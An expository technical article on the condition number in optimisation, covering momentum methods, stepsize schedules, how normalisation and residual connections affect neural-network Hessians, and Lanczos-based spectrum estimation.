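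Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč (2026) proved in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* that Polyak's settings for heavy-ball momentum converge on every L-smooth, μ-strongly convex function if the condition number κ is below 9 + 4√5, about 17.9. For every κ above that threshold, there is such a function on which the distance to the minimum grows exponentially.

Other settings of η and β avoid the divergence but lose the speedup. In *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) proved that for every fixed η and β, either the rate on quadratics is no better than 1 − O(1/κ), or there is a function of two variables on which the method cycles forever through the corners of a regular polygon. In *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) extended the result to functions of one variable by rotating these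 cycles and projecting them onto a line.

Hernanz (2026) proved in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* that, for large κ, the best worst-case factor for heavy-ball is about 1 − 8/κ per step, compared with 1 − 2/κ for gradient descent. Momentum therefore makes heavy-ball at most four times as fast in the worst case. The settings that come close to this factor use nearly the same β as Polyak's but a much smaller η, about 13 times smaller at κ = 10,000.

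These worst cases are somewhat artificial, because the functions on which Hernanz's bound limits the rate have no second derivative at the minimum. If the Hessian is continuous at the minimum, heavy-ball momentum with Polyak's settings speeds up to the √κ rate once it gets close enough. It may never get that close, though, and Goujaud and colleagues found that it can still cycle when the function is required to be smoother.

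Nesterov's accelerated gradient method of 1983 repairs this by changing where it computes the gradient. It first takes the momentum step and then computes the gradient at the point it has reached:

yₖ = θₖ + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)
θₖ₊₁ = yₖ − η∇L(yₖ)

On a quadratic, the mode with eigenvalue λ now follows cₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)[(1 + β)cₖ − βcₖ₋₁]. The factor 1 − ηλ multiplies both the current displacement and the momentum. With the standard choice η = 1/λmax, this factor is zero for the steepest mode, so momentum cannot build up there.

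For an L-smooth, μ-strongly convex function, the standard settings are η = 1/L and β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). The distance to the minimum then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − 1/√κ)^(k/2), up to a constant factor. The table gives the number of steps each rate implies for reducing the distance by a factor of a million at κ = 10,000, ignoring transients.

| Method | On quadratics | On all L-smooth, μ-strongly convex functions |
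|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed η | 69,078 | 69,078 |
| Heavy-ball, Polyak's settings | 691 | can diverge |
| Heavy-ball, Hernanz's settings | about 18,800 | about 18,800 |
| Nesterov, standard settings | 1,375 | at most 2,750 |

Nesterov's method is half as fast as heavy-ball momentum on quadratics, but its guarantee also holds when the curvature varies. The later triple momentum method lowers the last figure to 1,375. *On the oracle complexity of smooth strongly convex minimization* (2021) proves that no first-order method can guarantee a better rate for the distance to the minimizer when the dimension is large.

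### Varying the learning rate alone

On strongly convex functions, Altschuler and Parrilo's silver schedule gives gradient descent a κ^0.786 dependence on the condition number. The schedule also speeds up gradient descent on convex functions that are not strongly convex.

For such functions, Altschuler and Parrilo (2023) give an explicit formula in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II*. The ith learning rate is (1 + ρ^(ν−1))/L, where ρ = 1 + √2 is the silver ratio and ν is the number of times that 2 divides i. The first eight learning rates, in units of 1/L, are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41 and 6.83. Half of all steps are 1.41/L, well below the stability limit of 2/L, but the rare long steps keep growing, and the longest in a run of 1,023 steps is about 1,155/L. The loss can rise after a long step, so the guarantee holds only for the schedule as a whole.

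With the silver schedule, the loss gap after n steps is at most on the order of 1/n^1.27, compared with 1/n for a fixed learning rate and 1/n² for Nesterov's method. To make the bound ten times smaller, the silver schedule needs about 6 times as many steps, a fixed learning rate 10 times as many, and Nesterov's method about 3 times as many.

Until 2026, nobody had ruled out a schedule as fast as Nesterov's method. That year, Ma and Chen showed that the gap cannot shrink faster than about 1/n^1.93 for nonnegative learning rates fixed in advance. By September, Liu and Ye had proved lower bounds with the silver exponents for both convex and strongly convex functions, but with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of n or κ. Jeong and Hong removed that factor in November, so the silver schedule is optimal up to a constant on convex functions too.

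For a restricted class of functions, varying the learning rate can give the full improvement from κ to √κ. Liu and Ye describe a result of Altschuler and Parrilo for losses that are sums of strongly convex functions of one variable each. If the reciprocals of the learning rates are drawn independently from the arcsine distribution between μ and L, the error shrinks in the long run by a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step with probability 1, the same as for heavy-ball momentum on a quadratic. The roots of Chebyshev polynomials approach the arcsine distribution as the degree grows.

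## Why neural networks are ill-conditioned and what normalisation changes

The condition number of a neural network depends on its training data, on how its layers multiply one another and on the scale of its weights. Changing any of these can speed up training without changing the optimiser.

The simplest case is a linear model, which predicts wᵀx. With the loss ½(wᵀx − t)² on each example, the gradient is the average of (wᵀx − t)x, and the Hessian is

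H = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

This Hessian is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. It doesn't depend on the weights or the targets, so the inputs alone determine κ. The curvature along a direction v is the average of (vᵀx)², which is the mean squared change in the output when w moves by v.

Suppose the inputs have 100 independent features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and the model has no bias term (an adjustable constant added to the output). With plenty of data, H has 2s on the diagonal and 1s everywhere else. Raising all the weights together changes the output a lot, because the features are mostly positive and their effects add up. The eigenvalue in that direction is 101, while the eigenvalue in the 99 perpendicular directions is 1. So κ = 101, and gradient descent at the best fixed learning rate can take 698 steps to get a million times closer to the minimum. Subtracting 1 from every feature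 turns H into the identity matrix, so κ = 1 and gradient descent can reach the minimum in one step.

Adding a bias without centring the inputs worsens the conditioning. Raising the bias by 1 has nearly the same effect as raising every weight by 0.01, so the loss is almost flat in the direction that raises one and lowers the other in that proportion. The smallest eigenvalue drops to about 0.01, and κ rises to about 10,400. If the inputs are centred, κ is 1 again, even with a bias.

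This argument goes back to 1990, when Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, computed the spectrum for n independent inputs with mean m and variance v. With unlimited data, one eigenvalue is nm² + v and all the others are v. They also showed that with centred inputs and only α examples per input, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between v(1 − √α)²/α and v(1 + √α)²/α. With 100 inputs, κ is about 1.5 for 10,000 examples, 9 for 400 and about 480 for 120, because small samples contain chance correlations even when the features are independent.

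True correlations between features also raise the condition number κ, however much data there is. Two centred features with variance 1 and correlation 0.99 give eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, so κ = 199. Differences in units can raise κ too. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 100, κ is at least 10,000.

### The same problem inside the network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each one multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to every entry and applies a nonlinear function, such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. A single unit in a hidden layer therefore resembles a small linear model with activations as its features. For its weights and bias, the block of the Hessian is

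(1/N) Σⱼ sⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ

where hⱼ lists the incoming activations on example j, with an extra 1 for the bias, and sⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's total input.

Activations with a nonzero mean thus cause the same problem as inputs with a nonzero mean. Le Cun and colleagues used this to explain why networks with tanh units train faster than networks with logistic units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If 1,000 independent activations have mean 0.5 and variance 0.05, and sⱼ is constant, the Hessian for the weights alone has κ of about 5,000. ReLU activations are never negative, so they have this problem too. Le Cun and colleagues suggested subtracting a running average from each activation, which is half of what batch normalisation did 25 years later. They also suggested dividing each unit's learning rate by its number of inputs.

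Activations can also differ in scale and be correlated with each other. In addition, sⱼ varies between examples, and no transformation of the activations removes this variation.

### Rescaling without changing the function

A network can compute the same function with very different weights, and the largest stable learning rate can differ between them. In the loss ½(uv − 1)², u and v stand for the weights of two successive layers. Every point u = a, v = 1/a is a minimum with the same product, uv = 1. The second derivatives there are v² and u², and the mixed derivative is 1, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are a² + 1/a² and 0. The larger eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is 2 at a = 1, and gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 1. At a = 10 the sharpness is 100.01, and the limit is about 0.02.

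As with the line of minima x + y = 1, the zero eigenvalue doesn't slow gradient descent, so this small problem isn't ill-conditioned at either point. Ill-conditioning appears when the same learning rate is used for several such pairs with different values of a. If the loss is the sum of two such terms, one with a = 1 and the other with a = 10, the nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and about 100, a ratio of about 50. Small gradient steps leave u² − v² almost unchanged for each pair, so training does not rebalance them.

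ReLU networks have this freedom at every hidden unit, because one can multiply the unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The Hessian at a minimum therefore always has zero eigenvalues. Lange, Helfrich and Ye (2021), in *Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Neural Network Training*, proved that if these are the only zero eigenvalues, gradient descent close to a minimum still converges at the usual rate, with κ computed from the nonzero eigenvalues. The rest of this section uses this definition of κ for networks unless stated otherwise.

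Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, derived a bound for matrices. They fit a product W₁W₂ to a target matrix with squared loss and then replace the factors with W₁/a and aW₂. The curvature with respect to the shrunken factor grows by a², and the curvature with respect to the enlarged factor falls by a². Comparing the two gives

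λmax/λmin ≥ a⁴ · σmax(W₂)² / σmin(W₁)²

where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values, the most and the least that a matrix stretches any vector. At a = 100, a⁴ is 100 million.

The derivation requires a Hessian without negative eigenvalues. In this problem, the symmetry gives such a Hessian zero eigenvalues as well, so λmax/λmin is infinite even before the rescaling. The factor a⁴ still measures how much the rescaling slows the enlarged matrix's change relative to its size. The largest stable learning rate shrinks by a², and at any given learning rate the enlarged matrix changes a² times more slowly relative to its size. Training therefore adjusts the other matrix almost entirely.

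Sakamoto and colleagues tested this on 64 × 64 random matrices with a = 100 and three learning rates. Gradient descent diverged at the two larger rates, and at the smallest its loss levelled off orders of magnitude above the balanced version's. Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, converged at all three rates but more slowly than with a = 1.

### Depth

The output of a deep network depends on a product of weight matrices. Multiplying matrices can compound small differences in how much they stretch different directions. If 20 matrices each multiply lengths by 1.1 in one direction and 0.9 in another, their product multiplies them by 6.7 and 0.12, a ratio of 55. Curvature depends on the square of the stretch, so the curvatures in the two directions differ by a factor of about 3,000.

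Random matrices do not line up like this, so the growth is slower. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, studied it through the Gauss-Newton matrix G, the part of the Hessian that remains when one replaces the network with its linear approximation. With squared loss, G equals the Hessian wherever the network fits the data exactly. For a network WVx with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, they proved

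κ(G) ≤ κ(Σ) · (σmax(W)² + σmax(V)²) / (σmin(W)² + σmin(V)²)

where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. The data and the weights each contribute a factor, so badly conditioned inputs can make the whole network badly conditioned, and perfect inputs do not guarantee a well-conditioned network. For deeper linear networks, the second factor becomes a weighted average over the layers.

On whitened images of handwritten digits (transformed so that Σ is the identity), κ(G) at initialisation grew with the square of the depth when the width was fixed. Widening the layers in proportion to the depth slowed or reversed this growth. The benefit of width may not carry over to all nonlinear networks, because κ(G) increased with width in a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of zeroing them.

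Depth separates the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues even when the data and the weights are as even as possible. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied linear networks with L layers, whitened data and weight matrices that stretch all the directions in use by the same amount. They proved that as training converges, these eigenvalues form two clusters, with those in the upper cluster L times as large as those in the lower. The upper cluster corresponds to changes that every layer can make, so L equal contributions add up, while the lower cluster corresponds to changes that only the first or the last layer can make. In simulations with 2 to 7 layers, the measured ratio closely matched L.

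Their result implies that large outlying eigenvalues can have causes other than uneven data. But a factor of L is modest, since it gives κ = 100 for a network of 100 layers. Depth worsens the conditioning more when the weight matrices stretch some directions much more than others.

Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, gives a rough check on whether κ(G) matters in a real network. Zhao and colleagues pruned a 20-layer image classifier before training and found that heavier pruning went with a larger κ(G) and slower training. Pruning changes more than the conditioning, so this correlation doesn't show that the larger κ(G) slowed training.

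### Standardised inputs and initial weights

Subtracting the mean from every input feature removes the large eigenvalue from the centring example, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in units. Neither changes the correlations between features. Whitening removes them, but it needs the covariance of every pair of features. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) collects practical tricks for training and explains why they work. A lecture note, *Machine Learning* (2025), presents normalisation as an attempt to turn the Hessian into the identity matrix, which is hard to do exactly because the Hessian keeps changing as a deep network trains.

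Good initialisation reduces the differences in scale between layers. If a unit has n inputs of about size 1, and its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n, its total input is also about size 1. ReLU discards half of the signal on average, so the usual variance for ReLU networks is 2/n. If the weights were twice as large, the signal would double at every layer and be about a million times too large after 20 layers.

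Even at the right overall scale, a random matrix stretches some directions much more than others. Orthogonal initialisation removes this difference by making all the singular values of each matrix equal. In the bound for linear networks, the weights then contribute a factor of 1, which leaves only the conditioning of the data. Training can undo this effect, however, because initialisation sets only the starting weights.

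### Batch normalisation as preconditioning

Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, standardises a network's activations throughout training. For each unit, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so that training can still give the activations a different mean and scale.

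Let A be the matrix whose rows are the activations hⱼ. The block of the Hessian for one unit is AᵀSA, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries sⱼ/N. When all the sⱼ are positive, the block's condition number is at most κ(A)²κ(S). Lange and colleagues proved that centring the activations never increases κ(A). Dividing by the standard deviations then brings κ(A) within a factor of √(n + 1) of the best value that any separate rescaling of the n activations could achieve, a bound they call pessimistic. If the standard deviations range from 0.01 to 1, the scaling can reduce the block's condition number by a factor of up to 10,000.

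Training a network with batch normalisation is closely related to training an ordinary network with a modified gradient, a technique called preconditioning. For a single step, the two are equivalent if one treats the batch means and standard deviations as constants when computing the gradient. Lange and colleagues built an optimiser that applies only the modified gradient to an unchanged network. It generally performed about as well as batch normalisation, and better with very small batches. This is good evidence that much of the benefit of batch normalisation comes from conditioning.

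The analysis covers one layer and one step at a time. Normalisation does not remove the correlations between activations or the variation in S. In practice, batch normalisation also passes gradients through the means and standard deviations, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for the benefits of this.

### What happened when batch normalisation was removed

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used Hessian-vector products to estimate the Hessian's spectrum for whole image classifiers with up to tens of millions of parameters. A few eigenvalues grew far larger than the rest in networks without batch normalisation, but these outliers were much closer to the bulk of the spectrum in networks with it.

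They argue that outliers slow training in two ways. The first is slow progress in the flat directions. These directions mattered for the loss, because in a 32-layer classifier without batch normalisation, eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues.

The second was that, in the same network, nearly all of the gradient from a small batch lay in the directions of the ten largest eigenvalues, so each step moved the parameters little along the flat directions. The gradient was also almost perpendicular to the line from the current parameters to those at the end of training. Both effects were much weaker with batch normalisation.

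To test this explanation, Ghorbani and colleagues trained the 32-layer classifier with means and standard deviations from the whole training set instead of the current batch. The outliers came back, and training was much slower. The largest eigenvalue was roughly the same in both versions, so it could not explain the difference in speed, but its size relative to the other eigenvalues could. The change also removes the noise from normalising with a different batch at each step, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the spectrum.

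The preconditioning analysis by Lange and colleagues does not explain this slowdown, because statistics from the whole training set centre and scale the activations at least as accurately as those from one batch. Their optimiser even worked better with running averages than with the statistics of a single batch. Batch normalisation must therefore do something beyond centring and scaling, and the gradients that pass through the batch statistics are one candidate.

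### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over all the activations in a layer for one example, instead of over a batch for one activation. It works with batches of any size and is standard in the transformer networks behind language models. It keeps the overall scale of the activations from drifting from layer to layer. But an activation that is large on every example stays large relative to the others, so layer normalisation does not remove the nonzero means and unequal scales that batch normalisation removes.

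In *XQC*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) trained reinforcement learning critics, which are networks that learn to predict future rewards, with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. They tested each option with two loss functions, and with or without rescaling the weights to a fixed length, which made 12 designs. They ran each design five times on a simulated task in which a dog-like robot learns to trot. Some Hessians had negative eigenvalues, so κ here is the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue.

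κ was at least ten times smaller with batch normalisation than without it. With layer normalisation, large outlier eigenvalues appeared and grew during training. Designs with a smaller κ generally got higher rewards, even though all were trained with Adam, which already compensates for some of the uneven curvature. The spectra come from a single task, but the design with the smallest κ was competitive with the best existing methods on 55 tasks, with about 4.5 times fewer parameters than its closest rival.

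Both kinds of normalisation also make a layer's normalised output independent of the scale of its weights, provided the normalisation comes directly after them. Doubling the weights then halves their gradient, so a gradient step changes them by a quarter as much relative to their size. The effective learning rate therefore falls as the weights grow. Palenicek and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to prevent this.

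*SimpleGPT* (2026) considers the curvature of the loss with respect to a layer's input. For a plain linear layer, this curvature grows with the square of the size of the weights, but with normalisation it does not depend on their size. Normalisation therefore removes one cause of high sharpness, though lower sharpness does not by itself mean a smaller κ.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a linear layer multiplies by W + I instead of W. If W is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0.1 and 2, those of W + I lie between 1.1 and 3. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from 20 to 2.7, so the product over many layers is much less ill-conditioned. Zhao and colleagues used this argument to explain why residual connections help. The simple shift doesn't hold for random matrices in general, but in their measurements at initialisation, residual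 connections reduced κ(G) on both digits and photographs.

The number of layers each connection skips also matters. *Demystifying ResNet* (2016) analyses the Hessian when the weights start at zero. κ does not depend on the network's depth if each connection skips two layers, but if each skips only one, κ grows without limit as layers are added, as it does with no skip connections. With connections that skip more than two layers, training starts at a very flat point that is hard to leave.

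The effect of residual connections is less clear in trained networks. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing them from a 32-layer classifier made all the eigenvalues smaller, contrary to earlier visualisations by Hao Li and colleagues in which these connections smoothed the loss landscape. This doesn't contradict the results on κ, which depends only on the ratio of eigenvalues, not their size. Another explanation, from *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), is that residual connections help partly by removing places in the loss landscape that slow learning, where units become redundant or stop contributing.

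### Other explanations of why normalisation helps

Ioffe and Szegedy had a different reason for batch normalisation. They argued that the distribution of each layer's inputs shifts as earlier layers learn, and that fixing its mean and scale lets each layer learn more steadily. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that batch normalisation's success did not necessarily come from reducing these shifts. They proved that, under certain conditions, it makes the loss smoother with respect to a single layer's weights. Ghorbani and colleagues object that smoothness within each layer does not determine the smoothness of the whole loss. Their two networks had nearly the same sharpness but trained at very different speeds, which is evidence that smoothness is not the full explanation.

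Another explanation for why normalisation helps is that it keeps signals from growing or vanishing as they pass through the layers. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes such growth or vanishing as a central difficulty in training very deep networks, and points out that the Fixup and SkipInit methods train them without normalisation. These methods use carefully chosen initial weights and scale down the layers' contributions before adding them to the residual connections. This explanation overlaps with the one based on conditioning, because signals that grow from layer to layer also create differences in curvature between layers.

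Hadi Daneshmand and colleagues showed in 2020 that very deep linear networks without normalisation undergo rank collapse, in which the activations for different examples become nearly proportional to one another, and that batch normalisation prevents this. Rank collapse leaves the second-moment matrix of the activations with one large eigenvalue and the rest close to zero, which is an extreme case of ill-conditioning.

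*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that normalisation layers limit a network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent, and that this effect compounds as more of these layers are added. This would explain why normalised networks do better on new data, which is a separate question from how quickly the training loss falls. The paper also notes that several earlier analyses of how batch normalisation affects convergence cover only simplified models far from modern networks. Zhao and colleagues likewise leave a bound on κ(G) for batch or layer normalisation to future work.

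## What the whole spectrum adds to the condition number

The condition number uses two eigenvalues out of n, and the step counts based on it assume the worst starting point. The loss curve depends on all the eigenvalues, and on how far the starting point is from the minimum along each eigenvector. On a quadratic, the loss gap after k steps is, as before,

½ Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏcᵢ²

where cᵢ is the starting displacement along qᵢ. At a given η, the largest and smallest eigenvalues fix the slowest of the factors (1 − ηλᵢ)². They don't fix how much of the loss shrinks that slowly.

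### Two problems with the same condition number

Two quadratics have 100 modes each, and every mode has a curvature of either 1 or 100, so κ = 100 in both. The starting displacement is 1 in every mode, and η = 0.01. One step then reduces the displacement to zero in each mode of curvature 100 and shrinks it by 1% in each mode of curvature 1.

The mostly steep problem has 99 modes of curvature 100 and one of curvature 1. The mostly flat problem has the numbers reversed.

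| | Mostly steep | Mostly flat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 4,950.5 | 99.5 |
| Loss after 1 step | 0.49 | 48.5 |
| Loss after 100 steps | 0.067 | 6.6 |
| Steps to reach 1% of the starting loss | 1 | 195 |
| Steps to cut the distance a millionfold | 1,146 | 1,375 |

One step removes 99.99% of the loss in the mostly steep problem and about half of it in the mostly flat one. After that, both losses fall by 2% per step, as κ predicts. The step counts in the last row differ by only a fifth, because at very high accuracy the slow modes account for nearly all the steps. Training a network rarely requires such high accuracy, so the later phase that κ describes may never matter.

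The starting point can affect how quickly the loss falls as much as the spectrum does. Suppose the one flat mode in the mostly steep problem starts at a displacement of 100 instead of 1. It then contributes 5,000 to the loss, compared with 4,950 from all the steep modes together. One step again removes only about half of the loss, and reaching 1% of the initial loss again takes 195 steps.

The gradient is a misleading guide to where the loss is. Its component along qᵢ is gᵢ = λᵢcᵢ, so the loss in that mode is gᵢ²/(2λᵢ). For the same loss, a mode of curvature 100 contributes 100 times as much to the gradient's squared length as a mode of curvature 1. At the start of the mostly flat problem, the single steep mode holds half the loss but accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length.

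### Worst case and average case

The limit for momentum came from representing each method by a polynomial P, where P(λ) is the factor by which the method multiplies the error in the mode with eigenvalue λ. That worst-case analysis uses only the largest value of |P(λ)| between λmin and λmax. An average-case analysis instead assumes that the problem is drawn at random from some class. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) explains that, if the starting error is independent of the Hessian, the average squared error then depends on the mean of P(λ)² over the expected spectrum. For one step of gradient descent at η = 0.01, that mean is 0.0098 in the mostly steep problem and 0.970 in the mostly flat one, while the worst-case figure is 0.980 for both.

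*Average-case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation* (2020) uses this to derive the best method for each of several assumed spectrum shapes, such as uniform, exponential or Marchenko-Pastur. The eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix of many independent random inputs follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. How useful these methods are for networks depends on whether real spectra have these shapes, and the measurements below suggest that at least the tail does not.

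On a least-squares problem of fixed size, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue still sets the long-run convergence rate of gradient descent. The average-case theory in *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* (2020) is useful when the problem is large.

On a non-quadratic loss, a short stretch of high curvature can make κ = L/μ very large even if gradient descent crosses it in one step. Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Condition Numbers for First-Order Optimization*, start from x², whose second derivative is 2, and raise the second derivative to 2 + 2/ε between x = 1 and x = 1 + ε². With ε = 0.01, the altered stretch is 0.0001 long and κ rises from 1 to 101. Gradient descent with η = ½ still reaches the minimum in at most two steps from anywhere. The textbook step size, η = 2/(L + μ), is 0.0098, and with it each step near the minimum removes 2% of the remaining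 distance.

They proved that every smooth, strongly convex function has neighbours like this, with arbitrarily large κ, on which a given first-order method behaves almost as it does on the original function for any fixed number of steps. They suggest tuning η with conditions that are robust to tiny changes in the function. One of them bounds how strongly the gradient points towards the minimum, instead of how fast it changes between two arbitrary points.

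### Zero and negative eigenvalues

In networks, many eigenvalues are zero and some are negative, so the definition κ = λmax/λmin needs adjusting.

Zero eigenvalues don't slow gradient descent, so Zhao and colleagues divide the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix G by the smallest nonzero one and call the ratio the pseudo-condition number. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (AliAhmad and Shukla, 2026) does the same for Hessians with negative eigenvalues, using the eigenvalues' absolute values.

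Deciding which eigenvalues are zero is difficult because a computer almost never returns exactly 0. Each computed eigenvalue has a rounding error of roughly the rounding unit times the largest eigenvalue. In double precision that unit is about 10⁻¹⁶, and AliAhmad and Shukla discard every eigenvalue smaller than about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the largest to be safe. In single precision the unit is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an eigenvalue ten million times smaller than the largest is barely distinguishable from rounding error.

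If the spectrum has a clear gap between the small eigenvalues and the rounding errors, the cutoff barely affects κ. If the eigenvalues run down to the rounding level without a gap, the cutoff determines κ. For the same network, a cutoff at 10⁻⁹ of the largest eigenvalue gives κ ≈ 10⁹, and a cutoff at 10⁻¹² gives κ ≈ 10¹², so a published condition number is hard to interpret without its cutoff. Zhao and colleagues saw both situations in a ReLU network with 20 hidden units. At initialisation, κ(G) was fairly insensitive to how many eigenvalues they counted as nonzero, but after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) it was very sensitive.

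The loss is much less sensitive to the cutoff, because very flat modes contribute so little to it. A mode with λ = 10⁻⁹ would need a displacement about 31,600 times as large to contribute as much loss as a mode with λ = 1. Moving the cutoff can therefore change κ a thousandfold while barely changing the predicted loss curve, unless the starting point is extremely far from the minimum along the flattest modes.

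When the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue λ, 1 − ηλ is greater than 1, so the displacement along that eigenvector grows. With λ = −1 and η = 0.01, it grows by 1% per step and doubles in 70 steps. This growth lowers the loss, which is the goal of training, but the quadratic has no minimum, so there is no loss gap to compute. The ratio of absolute eigenvalues still shows how slow the slowest mode is compared with the steepest. It can't give the number of steps to convergence, because gradient descent on such a quadratic doesn't converge.

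One way around this is to split the Hessian into H = G + R. The Gauss-Newton part G has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. R contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs, each weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Replacing H with G gives a quadratic that has a minimum but ignores any curvature in R.

### Hessian-vector products and Lanczos quadrature

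The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so all the practical ways to measure its spectrum use Hessian-vector products Hv. Backpropagating twice gives one:

Hv = ∇(gᵀv)

The first pass computes the gradient g. The dot product of g with the fixed vector v is a single number, and the second pass differentiates that number to get Hv. On the narrow valley ½(x² + 100y²) with v = (1, 1), the number is x + 100y and its gradient is (1, 100), which equals Hv. Programmers often call this Pearlmutter's trick.

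A few such products are enough for simple summaries of the spectrum. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) estimates the sharpness by multiplying a vector by H up to 15 times, rescaling the vector along the way. The component along the steepest eigenvector grows fastest and eventually dominates. The average eigenvalue comes from vectors v with random entries of +1 or −1, for which vᵀHv equals the sum of the eigenvalues on average. Neither number measures how the eigenvalues are spread out.

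Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum of H. It starts from a vector q₁ of length 1 and builds up a set of perpendicular directions. At each step it multiplies the newest direction by H, subtracts the components along the directions already found, and rescales what is left to length 1. The coefficients from these subtractions and rescalings form a small matrix T, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. After m steps T is m × m, and its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate those of H.

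When the curvatures are 1 and 100 and q₁ = (1, 1)/√2, the product Hq₁ is (1, 100)/√2. Its component along q₁ is 50.5, and the remainder has length 49.5. A second step completes T, which has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 elsewhere. The eigenvalues of T are 1 and 100, the same as those of H.

For a Hessian with 100 million eigenvalues, 1,000 Lanczos steps give only 1,000 Ritz values, so each one represents a group of eigenvalues. Lanczos gives each Ritz value a weight, which approximates the squared length of q₁'s projection onto the eigenvectors in that group. A random q₁ has about the same squared length along every eigenvector, so a Ritz value with 1% of the weight represents about 1% of the eigenvalues. If q₁ is the gradient instead, the weights show how the gradient is distributed over the spectrum.

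Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the spectrum exactly. The smoothed spectrum estimated from 90 steps from each of 10 starting vectors matched the exact one very closely.

The number of steps also limits how small an eigenvalue can be resolved. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps reach 1/100, 90 steps reach 1/8,100, and 1,200 steps reach about 1/1,400,000. A study with 90 steps therefore can't measure a κ of a million, whatever the network.

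More steps also need more memory. In exact arithmetic, each new direction is automatically perpendicular to all but the last two, but rounding errors spoil this and false copies of eigenvalues appear. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) accepted the false copies, stored only three vectors and ran everything on one GPU. Meterez and colleagues found that storing only three vectors quickly lost accuracy at around 100 steps. They kept all 1,200 directions, about 750 gigabytes for each checkpoint, and spread them over 16 GPUs.

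### Bulk and outliers in image classifiers

The first Hessian spectra came from networks small enough for exact calculation. Sagun, Bottou and Le Cun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained small classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that almost all the eigenvalues were close to zero after training. Adding hidden units only added more eigenvalues near zero. They warned that theory that assumes the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues needs to be modified before it applies to neural networks.

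Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues formed a continuous bulk near zero, with a few large outliers. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes. This became the standard picture of the spectrum, and Papyan confirmed it in 2018 for an image classifier with 28 million parameters. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of epochs of training.

The numbers of training examples and classes explain most of the zeros. Each training example adds a matrix to G, and that matrix has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are classes. With 50,000 examples and 10 classes, G has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 98% of its 28 million eigenvalues must be zero.

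*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) later explained where the outliers come from. G is an average of outer products of gradients, one for each pairing of an example with a possible label. These gradients cluster by true class and by possible label. The mean of all the gradients produces the largest eigenvalue, as uncentred inputs do in a linear model. The differences between class means produce the next C − 1 outliers, where C is the number of classes, and the finer clusters produce about C² smaller ones. The variation within the clusters produces the bulk. Papyan tested this by subtracting each component in turn and checking that the matching feature disappeared from the spectrum.

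Most of the bulk of the Hessian itself came from R in Papyan's 2018 measurements, and R was never negligible next to G. Replacing H with G in an image classifier therefore keeps the outliers but loses much of the bulk.

A spectrum like this resembles the mostly flat problem. A few outliers limit the learning rate, and the great majority of modes move slowly. How much that slows training depends on how much of the loss is in the bulk, which a histogram of eigenvalues doesn't show.

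### The spectrum of a language model

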